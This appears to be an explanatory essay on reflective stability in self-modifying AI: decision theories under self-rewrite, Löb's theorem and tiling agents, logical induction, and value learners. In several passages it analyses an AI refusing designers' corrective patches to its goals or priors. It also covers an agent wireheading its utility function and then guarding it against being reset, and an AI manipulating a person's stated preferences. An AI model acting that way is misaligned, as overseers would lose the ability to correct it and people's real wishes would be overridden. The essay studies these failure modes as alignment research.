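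This answer assumes that the agent can specify its successor in fine detail. Suppose instead that it could only keep CDT or switch entirely to FDT. Each predictor that scans the agent after the rewrite makes FDT worth $999,000 more than CDT, and each one that scanned it before makes FDT worth $1,000 less. The agent would then choose FDT unless it expected to meet more than 999 predictors that scanned it before the rewrite for every one that scans it after. A system that can shape its successor only roughly, for example by choosing its training data, might therefore get closer to FDT than one that can write any program.

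Every later successor keeps the exception. Arbital's *Son of CDT* explains that the new agent treats the moment when the CDT agent first wrote its code as special, and that every later successor treats that same moment as special. Son-of-CDT judges successors by the standard fixed at 7:00, and a successor without the exception would score lower by that standard.

Letting the agent rewrite itself earlier doesn't remove the problem. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has a copy of an AI's original source code. The researcher can release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The researcher is cautious and will release it only if confident that the AI will pay. The AI knows all this and can rewrite itself before the researcher decides.

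A patch that made the AI refuse all such demands would keep it safe, because the researcher would see from the original code that the AI was going to install the patch, and wouldn't release the virus. But the researcher bases the forecast on the original code, which the AI can no longer change, so a CDT agent treats the forecast as fixed. If the virus is coming, the AI would lose $150 million with the patch and $100 million without it. If no virus is coming, the patch makes no difference. So the AI declines the patch, the researcher foresees this, and the AI loses $100 million. If it were sure that the virus was coming, it would pay $49 million to avoid being patched, since it would then lose $149 million in total instead of $150 million. Because the original code is older than the AI's first decision, a CDT agent would never accept the patch, however early it was offered.

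Soares and Fallenstein say that EDT is unstable for similar reasons. In the termite letter problem, an EDT agent can see before any letter arrives that people who would pay lose more on average than people who would refuse, so it would rewrite itself to refuse. Unlike son-of-CDT, its successor would one-box with both predictors, because an EDT agent treats its own rewrite at 7:00 as evidence of what a scan at 6:00 revealed. But the rewrite would not correct for anything the agent had already observed. If it had seen the coin land heads in counterfactual mugging, it would have no reason to build a successor that pays the $10.

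### Faults that do not correct themselves

Yudkowsky calls a property like this a reflectively consistent degree of freedom, meaning that it can take several values and an AI with any one of them would choose to keep it. Goals are the standard example, since Gandhi and the paperclip maximiser both want to keep their goals. Yudkowsky thinks decision theories are another, because son-of-CDT and UDT both seem stable. Prior probabilities may be a third, since an agent that reasons by Bayes' rule will want its copies to start from its own prior or an updated version of it.

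We can expect a self-improving AI to correct most faults, because they make it fail by its own standards. Examples are misunderstanding general relativity, playing poker badly and crashing when it sees a picture of a dolphin. But an AI that takes both boxes from the early scanner is succeeding by its own standards, so we can't expect it to correct this. Yudkowsky gives this difference as one reason why MIRI studied decision theory and not computer vision.

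So learning human values correctly is not enough for an AI that extrapolates them. Suppose the AI planning Ruth's park began as a CDT agent and rewrote itself on 1 March. The nursery forecasts the AI's orders by running a copy of its software. If the nursery obtained its copy in April, the AI's rewrite affected the forecast, so the pond scores 7.0 and the AI digs it. If the nursery is still running a copy from February, the AI treats the chance of finding water plants as fixed at 0.5. The pond then scores 3.0, and the AI plants the willow grove, which scores 3.6. The AI has the same view of Ruth's wishes in both cases, and asking her more questions about birds wouldn't change how it treats the February copy.

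Christiano, replying to Yudkowsky, agreed that such faults would not fix themselves. He thought it more promising to build an AI that defers to human judgement, including what people would conclude on reflection. Such an AI would give up its interim decision theory if people rejected it. That would make the interim theory less permanent, but only if the AI defers on decision theory as well as values.

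### Whether a causal start is harmless

Some people accept this derivation and still think designers should build an AI that uses causal decision theory (CDT). They argue that if an AI's code can affect the world only through the AI's actions, then the best code for the designers to write, given a set of values, picks the actions with the best effects. If other agents may read the code, the best design depends on who those agents are and what they will do. A very capable CDT agent could work that out better than its designers could, and it would have every reason to install whatever program would do best.

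On this view, son-of-CDT need not follow a neat formula. If agents like FDT do well in the actual world, the successor will look a lot like FDT. CDT's ordinary mistakes would last only until the AI rewrites itself, which might happen very soon. Nobody has fully defined an FDT agent either. Researchers should therefore spend their time on getting the AI's values right, since a self-improving AI won't do that for them. If the first very capable AI is on humanity's side, it may also prevent dangerous rivals from appearing, leaving none to exploit weaknesses in its decision theory.

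This argument is strong for predictions and copies made after the rewrite, which son-of-CDT handles well. But it often relies on the claim that son-of-CDT is by definition the best program to run, which is true only by the CDT agent's own calculation. In retro blackmail, son-of-CDT loses $100 million, while an agent that accepts the patch loses nothing. To show that starting with CDT is harmless, one has to show that few important correlations exist before the rewrite, or that little depends on them.

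Supporters of FDT think a good deal might depend on them. Their example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. A CDT proposer who knows that the responder will refuse anything under $9.99 offers $9.99 and keeps a cent. It might try to avoid this by building a successor that never offers more than $5. But a responder that can reconstruct the original program may still hold out for $9.99, knowing that a CDT agent that foresees this will build a successor that gives in. The CDT agent does foresee it, sees no way to affect it, and builds that successor. On this account, each successor has the same weakness as the agent that built it.

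The other side asks how the responder decides whom to squeeze. If it squeezes every agent whose existence traces back to some CDT agent, it will squeeze everyone, because some humans have been causal decision theorists. It would squeeze even an FDT agent built by their descendants. If the responder treats some kind of agent fairly, a CDT agent will build that kind. Punishing an agent for its ancestry rather than its choices would also be unfair by Yudkowsky and Soares's own standard. A successor might also hide its origin.

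FDT's supporters reply that son-of-CDT is a particular algorithm, which a rival could recognise without knowing what it descended from. That seems right if the rival has the original code, but less convincing if it has to guess. The danger arises only if a rival has different aims, can work out what the original program would do, and is still around to bargain with its successor. A stolen copy of an AI might make that possible. An AI that has already prevented rivals from arising would not face this danger.

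Copies of the AI made before the rewrite are less of a worry for CEV, because copies with the same aims don't face a prisoner's dilemma. Agents too far away to interact with could matter much more. If some of them reason as the AI does, that similarity existed before any rewrite, so no descendant of a CDT agent would take it into account. Someone who thinks most of the value at stake lies in cooperating with such agents will therefore see starting with CDT as a huge and permanent loss. Causal theorists answer that nothing we choose here can affect those agents, because mathematics stays the same whatever anyone does. Their critics reply that nobody claims to change mathematics, and that CDT also involves imagining acts that, in a deterministic world, were never going to happen.

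Supporters of FDT accept that a CDT agent might be good enough for a limited first task if it thinks only about a narrow range of nearby things and isn't free to rewrite itself. CEV meets neither condition, because it is open-ended and meant to be able to replace itself. The case for starting with CDT is therefore weakest for an AI that carries out CEV, although how much such an AI would lose depends on facts about its rivals that nobody knows yet.

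### Systems with no explicit rule

The derivation describes an agent that calculates expected utilities with a *do* operator and can install any program. A language model learns from large amounts of text and further training on feedback, without anyone writing such a formula into it, and it may reason causally about one problem and evidentially about another.

In *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues (2024) looked for signs that such systems might still have problems with reflective stability. They reasoned that an AI doing long tasks has to learn to drop part of its plan when fresh thought would lead it to do something else. If it applies this skill to everything, it may one day drop the goals its makers gave it. It could then lose goals that would not survive examination just as it got better at planning.

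One experiment gave GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 quadratic equations that don't factorise, with instructions to start by factoring and switch to the quadratic formula if necessary. The models were interrupted at intervals and asked whether it was time to switch. GPT-4 became noticeably more likely to say yes just before it switched, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

In another experiment, the models chose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion, and the researchers looked for cycles, such as preferring Gold to Silver, Silver to Copper and Copper to Gold. Someone with these preferences would pay a little for each swap and end up with the card they started with. GPT-4 had fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When asked whether to remove its cycles, GPT-4 chose to do so every time, under all six wordings of the question.

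Lucassen and colleagues call these results very preliminary, and both models are now old. The card experiment suggests that the more capable model was more inclined to make its preferences consistent. This is little evidence about decision theory, because almost everyone agrees that cyclic preferences are a mistake, and there is no such agreement about taking both boxes. A language model helping to design its successor might not go from CDT to son-of-CDT. It would probably have to use training data and tests, which may be too imprecise to produce an exception for predictors who scanned it before 7:00. The decision theory its successor inherits could depend on which arguments the model found convincing while designing it.

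AI already does some of this work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports an 11-week study of how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to Lorica's summary, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributes 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speedup ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the benchmark analysis, and including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4 times. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

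In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR was measuring speed and did not study how the models make decisions. But designers may have less time than the earlier pace suggested if they want to choose a starting decision theory before AI does most of the work on its own successors.

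## How an AI can trust successors it cannot predict

A self-improving AI with the right aim and a sound decision rule could still lose both when it rewrites itself. It cannot foresee everything a smarter successor would do. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, named this the Vingean principle after the writer Vernor Vinge, who had stressed how hard it is for people to predict anything smarter than themselves. The AI therefore has to reason about its successor in more abstract terms, which MIRI's *New report* (2015) calls Vingean reflection.

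An AI may be able to trust a successor without predicting its actions. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of the chess computer Deep Blue, whose programmers couldn't foresee its moves but knew that it would try to win. They could predict the outcome of the game better than the next move. Chess has a simple goal, though, and most work is harder to verify. MIRI's technical research agenda contrasts a military drone with an AI general. Engineers could use present-day methods to verify that the drone obeys its rules of engagement. An AI that extrapolates human wishes is more like the general, which has to run a whole war and come up with its own strategies, and nobody knows how to verify such a system.

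### Löb's theorem

Engineers already use formal logic to check software such as autopilots. Because a rewrite is such a serious decision, an AI might similarly insist on a mathematical proof that the rewrite is safe before making it. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found that a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 creates a problem for an AI with this policy.

Let T be a proof system that can handle arithmetic and reason about its own proofs. Write T ⊢ φ for the fact that T proves the statement φ, and □φ for the statement "T proves φ", which T can itself discuss. Anyone who relies on T believes □φ → φ for every φ, meaning that whatever T proves is true. Löb's theorem is that

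if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ

T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only when it can prove φ anyway. The argument uses a self-referential statement L: "if T proves L, then φ". Suppose T proves □φ → φ.

1. T can show that if it proves L, it also proves "if T proves L, then φ", because that is what L states.
2. T can show that if it proves L, it also proves that it proves L, because a proof is something it can check.
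3. From these, T can show that if it proves L, it proves φ.
4. Since T proves □φ → φ, it can now show that if it proves L, then φ is true.
5. That last statement is L, so T has just proved L.
6. T can check this proof too, so it knows that it proves L, and φ follows by step 4.

These steps apply to any statement φ. If φ is "1 = 2", a consistent T cannot prove that a proof of 1 = 2 would be correct. T therefore cannot prove that no such proof exists. This is Kurt Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

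### Why each generation has to be weaker

Suppose the AI planning Ruth and Omar's park takes an act *b* only if T proves G(b), the statement that *b* is good for the park. The AI wants to build a successor that follows the same rule with the same T but is better at thinking of possible acts.

From the successor's code, the AI can show that if the successor does *b*, then T proves G(b). To approve the successor, it has to show that if the successor does *b*, then G(b) is true. The missing step is □G(b) → G(b), and the AI needs it for every *b* the successor might think of, since it can't predict which one the successor will choose. By Löb's theorem, if T could prove this step for every *b*, it could prove G(b) for every *b*, including filling the pond with concrete. T would then be useless for planning parks, so if T is useful for that, the AI cannot approve the successor.

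The AI cannot trust all of its successor's proofs in advance. This is odd, because it can trust each proof once it has seen it, and it would act on any of them if it had found that proof itself.

An AI can approve a successor that uses a weaker proof system. Suppose the original system is T₀, T₁ is T₀ plus the assumption that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ adds the same assumption about T₁, and so on. An AI that uses T₁ can approve a successor that uses T₀, because it can assume that whatever T₀ proves is true. But each successor can approve only one that uses a still weaker system. An AI that began with T₁₀₀ and rewrote itself once a week would reach T₀ in less than two years, and could then approve no further successor that relied on T₀. Each version could also prove slightly less than the one before it, although self-improvement is supposed to make an AI more capable.

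Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that approve successors very similar to themselves, which then approve similar successors of their own. They called this tiling because the design repeats like a tile across a floor.

### Partial ways out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical methods that avoid the obstacle, but thought these only partly resolved the underlying puzzle. Others tried changing the logic. LessWrong's index of posts on *tiling agents* lists a 2014 attempt with an infinite hierarchy of systems and a 2015 draft using paraconsistent logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every statement.

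*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) instead restricts what the successor may do. If the successor only thinks and the original AI keeps control of all action, the original can decide whether to accept each judgement when it arrives, which is much easier to justify than vouching for every judgement the successor might make. For an AI rewriting itself, this could mean putting some of its own code off limits. That may be sensible for an AI with a limited task, but Yudkowsky wanted CEV to be able to replace itself entirely, and the code that controls action is the part one would most want to get right.

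*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the trouble arises in ordinary reasoning about knowledge as well as in arithmetic. Löb's proof needs only three principles: an agent knows what follows by simple inference from things it knows, knows what it knows, and knows whatever is provable. The standard logics of knowledge and belief include or imply these principles, so they become inconsistent once they contain sentences like L. Most models of agents in game theory, computer science and philosophy are based on one of these logics. The paper offers two weaker logics that avoid the inconsistency and still describe something like human knowledge.

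Another option is to stop requiring proof. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) discusses heuristic estimators, which would estimate a quantity from whatever arguments are available and revise the estimate when better ones turn up. Suppose such an estimator is given the information that a good argument exists for some number being large, but not the argument itself. An estimator with self-trust would raise its estimate at once. Löb's theorem doesn't seem to forbid this, because the estimator can revise its estimate later, whereas a proof system can't retract a theorem. This was a reason for hope, but nobody had built an estimator with this kind of self-trust.

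### What changes when beliefs have probabilities

Löb's argument fails for an agent that has degrees of belief. Demski and colleagues credit this 2013 observation to Stuart Armstrong.

The argument fails at step 2. A system that proves L can be certain that it proves L, because a proof either checks or doesn't. But an agent that gives L a probability of 0.99 can't be certain that this probability is at least 0.99. To avoid paradoxes about its own probabilities, it has to leave a small margin and be certain only that the probability is above, say, 0.9899. The margin can be arbitrarily small but not zero. Since L contains an exact threshold and the argument arrives at a slightly different one, step 5 doesn't recover L.

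A direct counterexample also shows that Löb's theorem doesn't carry over to probabilistic beliefs. An agent that has proved that 1 ≠ 2 gives this a probability close to 1. If it also knows that its probabilities for a statement and its opposite add up to 1, it can prove that it gives "1 = 2" a probability below 0.9. It can therefore prove "if I give 1 = 2 a probability of at least 0.9, then 1 = 2", because the condition is false. If Löb's theorem carried over, the agent would have to prove that 1 = 2, and it doesn't. Unlike the proof system in the park example, which was stuck because it couldn't rule out its own errors, the probabilistic agent can rule this one out by looking at its own beliefs.

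Losing Löb's theorem also has a drawback. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?* points out that some programs that cooperate by proving things about each other rely on the theorem, and their method doesn't directly extend to probabilities.

Some difficulties remain. MIRI notes that many of Gödel's obstacles reappeared in early probabilistic logics. One of them is procrastination. An AI must trust its successors enough to build them, but too much trust can keep it from doing anything else. Suppose the AI gets full credit for the pond whether it digs this year or in any later year. If it is confident that its successor will see to it, it loses nothing by leaving the job. The successor can reason the same way about the next version, so every version is confident that someone will dig the pond, and nobody ever does.

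Some researchers doubt that Löb's theorem is a practical barrier to building self-improving AI. People predict their own future behaviour quite well without a theory of self-reference, and programmers often prove things about particular programs even though no method works for every program. This objection is reasonable, but it gives less assurance that the AI will keep its aim. If each rewrite independently has a 99.9% chance of preserving the aim, the chance that it survives 1,000 rewrites is only about 37%. People who misjudge what they will do next year can usually correct the mistake, but an AI that has dropped its aim has no reason to restore it.

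### Logical uncertainty and logical induction

An agent that trusts its later reasoning expects to learn something from it. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this expectation, because it deals with uncertainty about observable facts and assumes that an agent already knows everything that follows from what it knows.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, illustrate two kinds of uncertainty with a computer whose program you know. You might be unsure of its output because the input depends on a coin you haven't seen. Or you might know the input and still be unsure, because the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even and you haven't done the calculation. The second kind is called logical uncertainty, and you can resolve it by thinking for longer, which wouldn't help with the coin.

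Under the standard rules of probability, a perfect reasoner cannot be uncertain about a mathematical fact. If one statement implies another, the other must be at least as probable. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is in fact 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is 7, as does any other statement, so a perfect reasoner has to be as sure of the digit as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

CEV involves a great deal of logical uncertainty. What Ruth would want after ten more years of reflection is the result of a long computation. An AI that knew everything about Ruth and had an exact definition of the extrapolation procedure could still be unsure of the result because it hadn't run the computation. A successor is valuable largely because it could carry the computation further.

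Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 30 cents corresponds to a probability of 0.3. Each day the reasoner posts its prices, a slow theorem prover adds to the list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell at the posted prices. A trader exploits the market if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A logical inductor is a computable reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. A trader is efficient if its running time on day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*.

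Suppose a reasoner prices every statement of the form "the *n*th digit of π is 7" at 20 cents. As far as anyone can tell, about one in ten of these statements is true. A trader that sells one share in each collects 20 cents per share and pays out 10 cents on average, so its profits keep growing. To prevent this, a logical inductor has to lower the price to about 10 cents, long before the theorem prover reaches those digits. Prices must also eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying a statement when its price was low and selling when it was high.

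Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist and gave an algorithm for one. A shorter version, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), lists twelve properties that people have wanted such a reasoner to have, such as good calibration and knowledge of its own beliefs. The design aimed at only two of them, that the beliefs are computable and that no efficient trader can exploit them. The other ten follow from those two, which is good evidence that the definition captures something real about reasoning.

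Self-trust is one of the ten. Let E_n(X) be the value that the reasoner expects for a quantity X on day *n*, and let *m* be some later day. Then, as *n* grows, the gap between the two sides of this expression shrinks to nothing:

E_n(X) ≈ E_n(E_m(X))

So a logical inductor that has run long enough doesn't think that X is low while expecting to learn tomorrow that X is high, because it would already have raised its estimate. A related theorem in *Logical Induction* is about single statements. If the inductor supposes that it will later give a statement a probability above 0.9, then on that supposition it gives the statement a probability of about 0.9 or more today. This is a probabilistic version of "whatever I prove later is true", the principle that the park AI needed and couldn't have.

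Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It wastes computing power, it has no way of directing its computation to particular questions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is. Its self-trust also applies to later states of the same inductor, while a successor might be a quite different program. Finally, a logical inductor only forms beliefs, so we have to add a rule for choosing actions before we can tell whether an AI would leave its successor alone.

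### The theorems of 2025

*Understanding Trust*, by Demski and colleagues, studies agents that follow updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent at one moment trusts an agent at another if, given the chance, it would not prefer to modify it. A set of properties tiles if the earlier versions of an agent with those properties trust the later ones, given a stated range of possible modifications. Causal decision theory does not meet this condition.

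Demski and colleagues first need a way to compare an agent that rewrites itself with one that doesn't. Suppose a robot uses a soldering iron to change its own circuits so that it will turn left at the next junction. Another robot only pretends to use the soldering iron, then turns left by choice. The two robots look the same from outside. Demski and colleagues define the effective policy of any policy that includes self-modification as the one that produces the same outward behaviour without self-modification.

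Under the fairness assumption, a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. A fair world can punish an agent for walking east, because the agent can walk another way, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because a world could otherwise punish agents for staying as they are.

An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses a whole policy at once, and a two-line proof shows that it can always do at least as well without rewriting itself. Any self-modifying policy has the same expected utility as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification.

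Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent settles everything in one enormous calculation at the start, so it never has to trust a later choice. Nobody could build a powerful AI that way. Real agents keep thinking as new situations arise, and the question was how to trust that thinking before it happens.

UDT 1.0 is more realistic because the agent chooses one act at a time, but the agent can want to rewrite itself. In the button problem, an agent that expects to press red in the other round would install a patch that made it press green in both. A proof that UDT 1.0 tiles has to exclude cases like this. Demski and colleagues first did so by assuming that no overall policy does better than the agent's individual choices. They disliked this assumption too, because it takes the agent's trust in its own decisions for granted.

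Their main theorem asks the agent to reason about how it decides. Suppose that in March the park AI is considering a patch that would make it plant willows if May is dry. The theorem has five assumptions:

| Assumption | What it means for the patch |
|---|---|
| Limited self-modification | The patch changes what the AI does on one observation, a dry May. It can't change the choice to install it or make the AI install further patches. |
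| Fine-grained fairness | Installing the patch is worth the same as pretending to install it, given that the AI will plant willows in a dry May anyway. |
| Faith in joint argmax | The AI expects doing "whatever the best plan for both months requires in May" to be worth at least as much as the best plan is worth, without knowing what that act is. |
| Action coordination | The AI is certain that the May act that looks best on its own is also part of the best plan for both months. |
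| Knowledge of the decision procedure | The AI is certain that it will choose by UDT 1.0 in May, though it needn't know what it will choose. |

"Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option with the highest score. The proof uses the assumptions one after another:

Value of installing the patch

= value of pretending to install it and planting willows in a dry May (fine-grained fairness)

≤ value of the best plan for both months with no patch in March (planting willows is only one possible plan)

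≤ value of the best unpatched act in March, if in May the AI does whatever that plan requires (faith in joint argmax)

= value of the best unpatched act in March, if in May the AI does whatever looks best on its own (action coordination)

= value of the best unpatched act in March (knowledge of the decision procedure)

The patch is therefore never worth more than leaving the decision until May. This result fits the Vingean principle better than the others do. In March the AI doesn't know whether it will plant willows, and it leaves the choice open because it knows what kind of choice it will be.

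### Knowing the value of a choice before making it

Trust in joint argmax is the weakest assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is.

Suppose the AI will choose among a thousand pond layouts in May, and the best of them would score 9 by its own calculations. In March it doesn't yet know which layout that is. The assumption requires it to expect a score of at least 9 from whichever layout comes out best. If it expects only 8, it will prefer a patch that fixes the winning layout in advance, which scores 9, to its own future judgement. Deep Blue's programmers knew it would play to win, but they couldn't have said how strong its position would be after its next move.

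An AI that expected 12 would also satisfy the assumption, which requires only that it not underrate its future choices. It would leave those choices alone because it was overconfident. The theorem shows when an agent will be content with itself, even though the agent may be wrong to be.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* weakens the assumption. It first proves that an error in the AI's estimate of its future choice can't make a patch look better by more than the size of that error. In the layout example, the AI underrates its future choice by 1, so no patch can look better by more than 1. The paper then considers an agent that faces the same choices repeatedly and learns from the results. Its average error over all rounds falls to zero, and so does the average advantage it sees in rewriting itself.

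One version of this result requires that what the AI does in March give it no evidence about what it will do in May, and that some March act be best whatever happens in May. Another version drops these conditions but requires the AI to keep trying every combination of ordinary acts forever, though less and less often. It doesn't have to try irreversible rewrites, since it can learn their value from ordinary acts that would have the same effects.

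This improves on assuming that the AI knows the answer beforehand. For CEV, the problem is that the guarantee limits only the average error. An AI that overrated a rewrite by 10 points on 100 occasions out of a million would have an average error of only 0.001, yet one of those occasions might be enough to lose the extrapolation target. The guarantee is also better suited to an AI that can replant the same park every year than to one whose choices affect all of humanity and can't be repeated.

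Another difficulty in combining UDT with logical induction is that a logical inductor has no probability for its own current state of belief. An updateless agent needs a probability for each thing it might observe, and for an agent that learns by thinking, each new state of its beliefs counts as an observation. But a logical inductor gives probabilities to only a finite list of statements at any one time, and a statement describing all those probabilities would be longer than any on the list. Demski and colleagues report that Sam Eisenstat, in unpublished work, found extra constraints that extend an inductor's beliefs to such statements. They conjecture that with a few more constraints UDT 1.0 would tile in this setting too, although they have not yet dealt with the poor starting beliefs of such an agent.

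Demski has since turned to a related question about agents that update. *Abram Demski*, his mentor page at the AI safety training programme MATS, describes a project that represents human scientific and philosophical progress as one logical inductor and AI progress as another, to study when one should trust the other. This is close to what CEV needs, because people who hand their reflection over to an extrapolation procedure have to trust conclusions they haven't reached themselves.

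### What the theorems would preserve in a value learner

A value learner that met all five assumptions would remain as open to evidence about Ruth as its designers made it. Its utility function covers both of its hypotheses about her values, quiet and wildlife, so it would have no reason to install a patch that settled the question early.

The theorems apply equally to a badly designed value learner, so it would preserve its design too. Suppose Ruth would want company on reflection, but the designers gave that hypothesis a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability, so the result stays at zero however often Ruth stops to chat. A programmer then suggests a patch to add the missing hypothesis. The AI foresees that after the patch it might build a bandstand, which scores badly for both quiet and wildlife. The patch can only make things worse by the AI's present standards,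 so the AI declines it. MIRI argues more generally that an AI with a "moral uncertainty" design may be willing to learn values within its framework and still resist any change to the framework if it is flawed.

The theorems also leave out the usual reason for building a successor, which is that it will think better. Fairness makes utility depend only on behaviour, so a program that reaches the same decisions in a tenth of the time has no higher utility. The limit on self-modification excludes most real rewrites, because changing a program's code usually alters its response to many observations at once. Demski and colleagues expect that this limit can be relaxed considerably, but they doubt that it can be removed for agents that learn, because an agent never sees all the consequences of a permanent change to itself.

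Fairness may also fail in ordinary situations. If other agents will deal only with programs whose code they can read, an AI gains by rewriting itself to be readable, even if it still makes the same decisions. And the theorems establish only that the AI doesn't strictly prefer to rewrite itself, so it may still do so if rewriting and not rewriting score equally.

Demski and colleagues want to extend the idea of trust to an AI's overseers. An AI that trusted its programmers in their sense would not want to interfere when they changed it, just as an agent using UDT 1.0 has no incentive to interfere with its own choice in May. But the proof works because the May choice maximises the same utility function as the March one. The programmer with the patch is trying to change that function, and none of these theorems gives the AI a reason to allow it.

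## When a value learner has reasons to steer what it learns

A value learner that keeps its design through every rewrite can still end up with the wrong values, because it gathers much of its evidence by interacting with people. Like the AI that could take Ruth to see the willow grove, it may have a reason to steer its learning toward the values that are easiest to satisfy. Whether it has such a reason depends on which values it uses to judge its plans. It could use the values it holds now, the values it will hold after learning, or each value hypothesis in the cases where that hypothesis is true.

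### Three ways to judge the same plan

One corner of the park is still empty, and the AI is planning it for a third resident, Lena. On reflection she would want either roses or vegetables, and the AI thinks these are equally likely. The soil suits roses better, so a rose garden scores 10 if she wants roses, while a vegetable patch scores 6 if she wants vegetables. The wrong choice scores 0.

If the AI plants roses without asking, its expected score is 0.5 × 10 = 5. If it plants vegetables without asking, its expected score is 0.5 × 6 = 3. If it asks Lena first, she will answer truthfully, but asking takes time, which lowers the score by 1. Its expected score is then 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 − 1 = 7.

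The AI could also press Lena by talking so warmly about roses, and so gloomily about slugs, that she says "roses" whatever she really wants. Suppose this also lowers the score by 1. If the AI judges by the values it will end up with, it expects a score of 10 − 1 = 9, because it will be sure that Lena wants roses and will plant them. But half the time she really wanted vegetables, so judged by what she wants, pressing her scores 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4.

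The AI's present values are a half-and-half mixture, in which a rose garden is worth 5 and a vegetable patch is worth 3. If it judges by these values, asking lowers the score by 1 and brings an even chance of having to plant the vegetable patch, so it scores 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 3.

| | Judged by present values | Judged by later values | Judged by each hypothesis where it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
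| Plant roses without asking | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Ask Lena | 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Press Lena to say "roses" | 4 | 9 | 4 |

It is easy to build an AI that judges by its present values without meaning to. The simple scoring formula for a value learner weights each hypothesis by P(v | e), its probability given the evidence so far. That works for a single act. In a plan that includes a question, it applies today's probabilities to a future in which the AI has already heard the answer. Armstrong avoids the mistake by scoring complete worlds:

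EU(a) = Σ_w P(w | a, e) × [ Σᵥ P(v | w) × Uᵥ(w) ]

Here a world *w* is a whole course of events, including what Lena says and what the AI then plants. The result now depends on P(v | w), the probability of a value hypothesis *v* in that world. If the designers' rule is that Lena wants whatever she says she wants, the hypothesis that she wants roses has probability 1 in every world where she says "roses", even if the AI pushed her into saying it. This gives the second column of scores. If the rule is about what she would want on reflection, an answer given under pressure is no evidence of that, which gives the third column.

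*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) gives a rule that rates acts by the values the agent will have afterwards. The rule is only as safe as the probabilities the designers supply. If the designers treat an answer given under pressure as worthless as evidence, the probabilities stay at 0.5 and pressing Lena scores 4. If they take every answer at face value, pressing her scores 9. The probabilities also have to reflect how Lena makes decisions.

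### Agents that can edit their own goals

An AI that judges by its later values and can rewrite itself can change those values without Lena. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three agents that differ in how they judge the future.

A hedonistic agent judges each future moment by the utility function it will have at that moment. One that plays chess through a text interface might find a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1, the highest possible value. Making this change is provably optimal for the agent, whatever is happening on the board. After that, its only concern may be to stop anyone from changing the utility function back.

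Everitt and colleagues' ignorant agent judges by its present utility function but does not foresee that a rewrite will change its later behaviour. It is therefore indifferent to rewriting itself and may do so by accident. Their realistic agent also uses its present utility function but foresees the change. It leaves the bug alone because a successor satisfied with any move would lose more games. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out acting optimally, its later versions will keep choosing the best acts by the original utility function.

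A realistic agent will resist designers who want to correct its goals, as the AI did when it declined the patch about Ruth's wish for company. Everitt and colleagues add that an agent that learns values by changing its utility function will want to become one that doesn't learn. In the park example, it would freeze its half-and-half mixture, plant roses and never speak to Lena.

An AI would not correct its own way of judging, whether it judges by its later values or its present ones. In either case, it would reject a patch that made it ask Lena honestly, because the patch would lower its score from 9 to 7 by its later values and from 5 to 3 by its present values. The AI would therefore keep whichever way of judging its designers gave it, just as it would keep son-of-CDT or UDT.

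The solution is to give the AI a single utility function that covers both hypotheses and applies each only in cases where it is true. Learning then changes the AI's beliefs about Lena but not its utility function. A realistic agent can protect this function from change and still want to ask her.

But the theorem covers only changes to the utility function, so the chess agent might still tamper with the program that reports who won. A companion paper, *Avoiding wireheading with value reinforcement learning*, proposes that the agent treat its reward signal as evidence about a utility function rather than as the goal itself. A constraint based on the agent's beliefs then removes the incentive to tamper, without the designers having to list every form of tampering.

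### Rules against steering

An AI can also steer what it learns by refusing to ask. Armstrong gives the example of an agent that assigns a probability of 0.5 to each of two values, baking cakes and killing people. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it knows that if it asks which value is right, the answer will be baking cakes. It would then bake one cake and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its values stay evenly split and it can cause three deaths for a score of 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so it avoids the question. If it could bake three cakes but cause only one death, it would have a strong incentive to ask.

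The agent knows what it would learn but doesn't take this into account until it hears it. With ordinary facts, someone who reasons by Bayes' rule already believes whatever they are sure that tomorrow's evidence will show. Armstrong proposes the same rule for values and calls it conservation of expected ethics. For every value hypothesis *v* and every act *a*,

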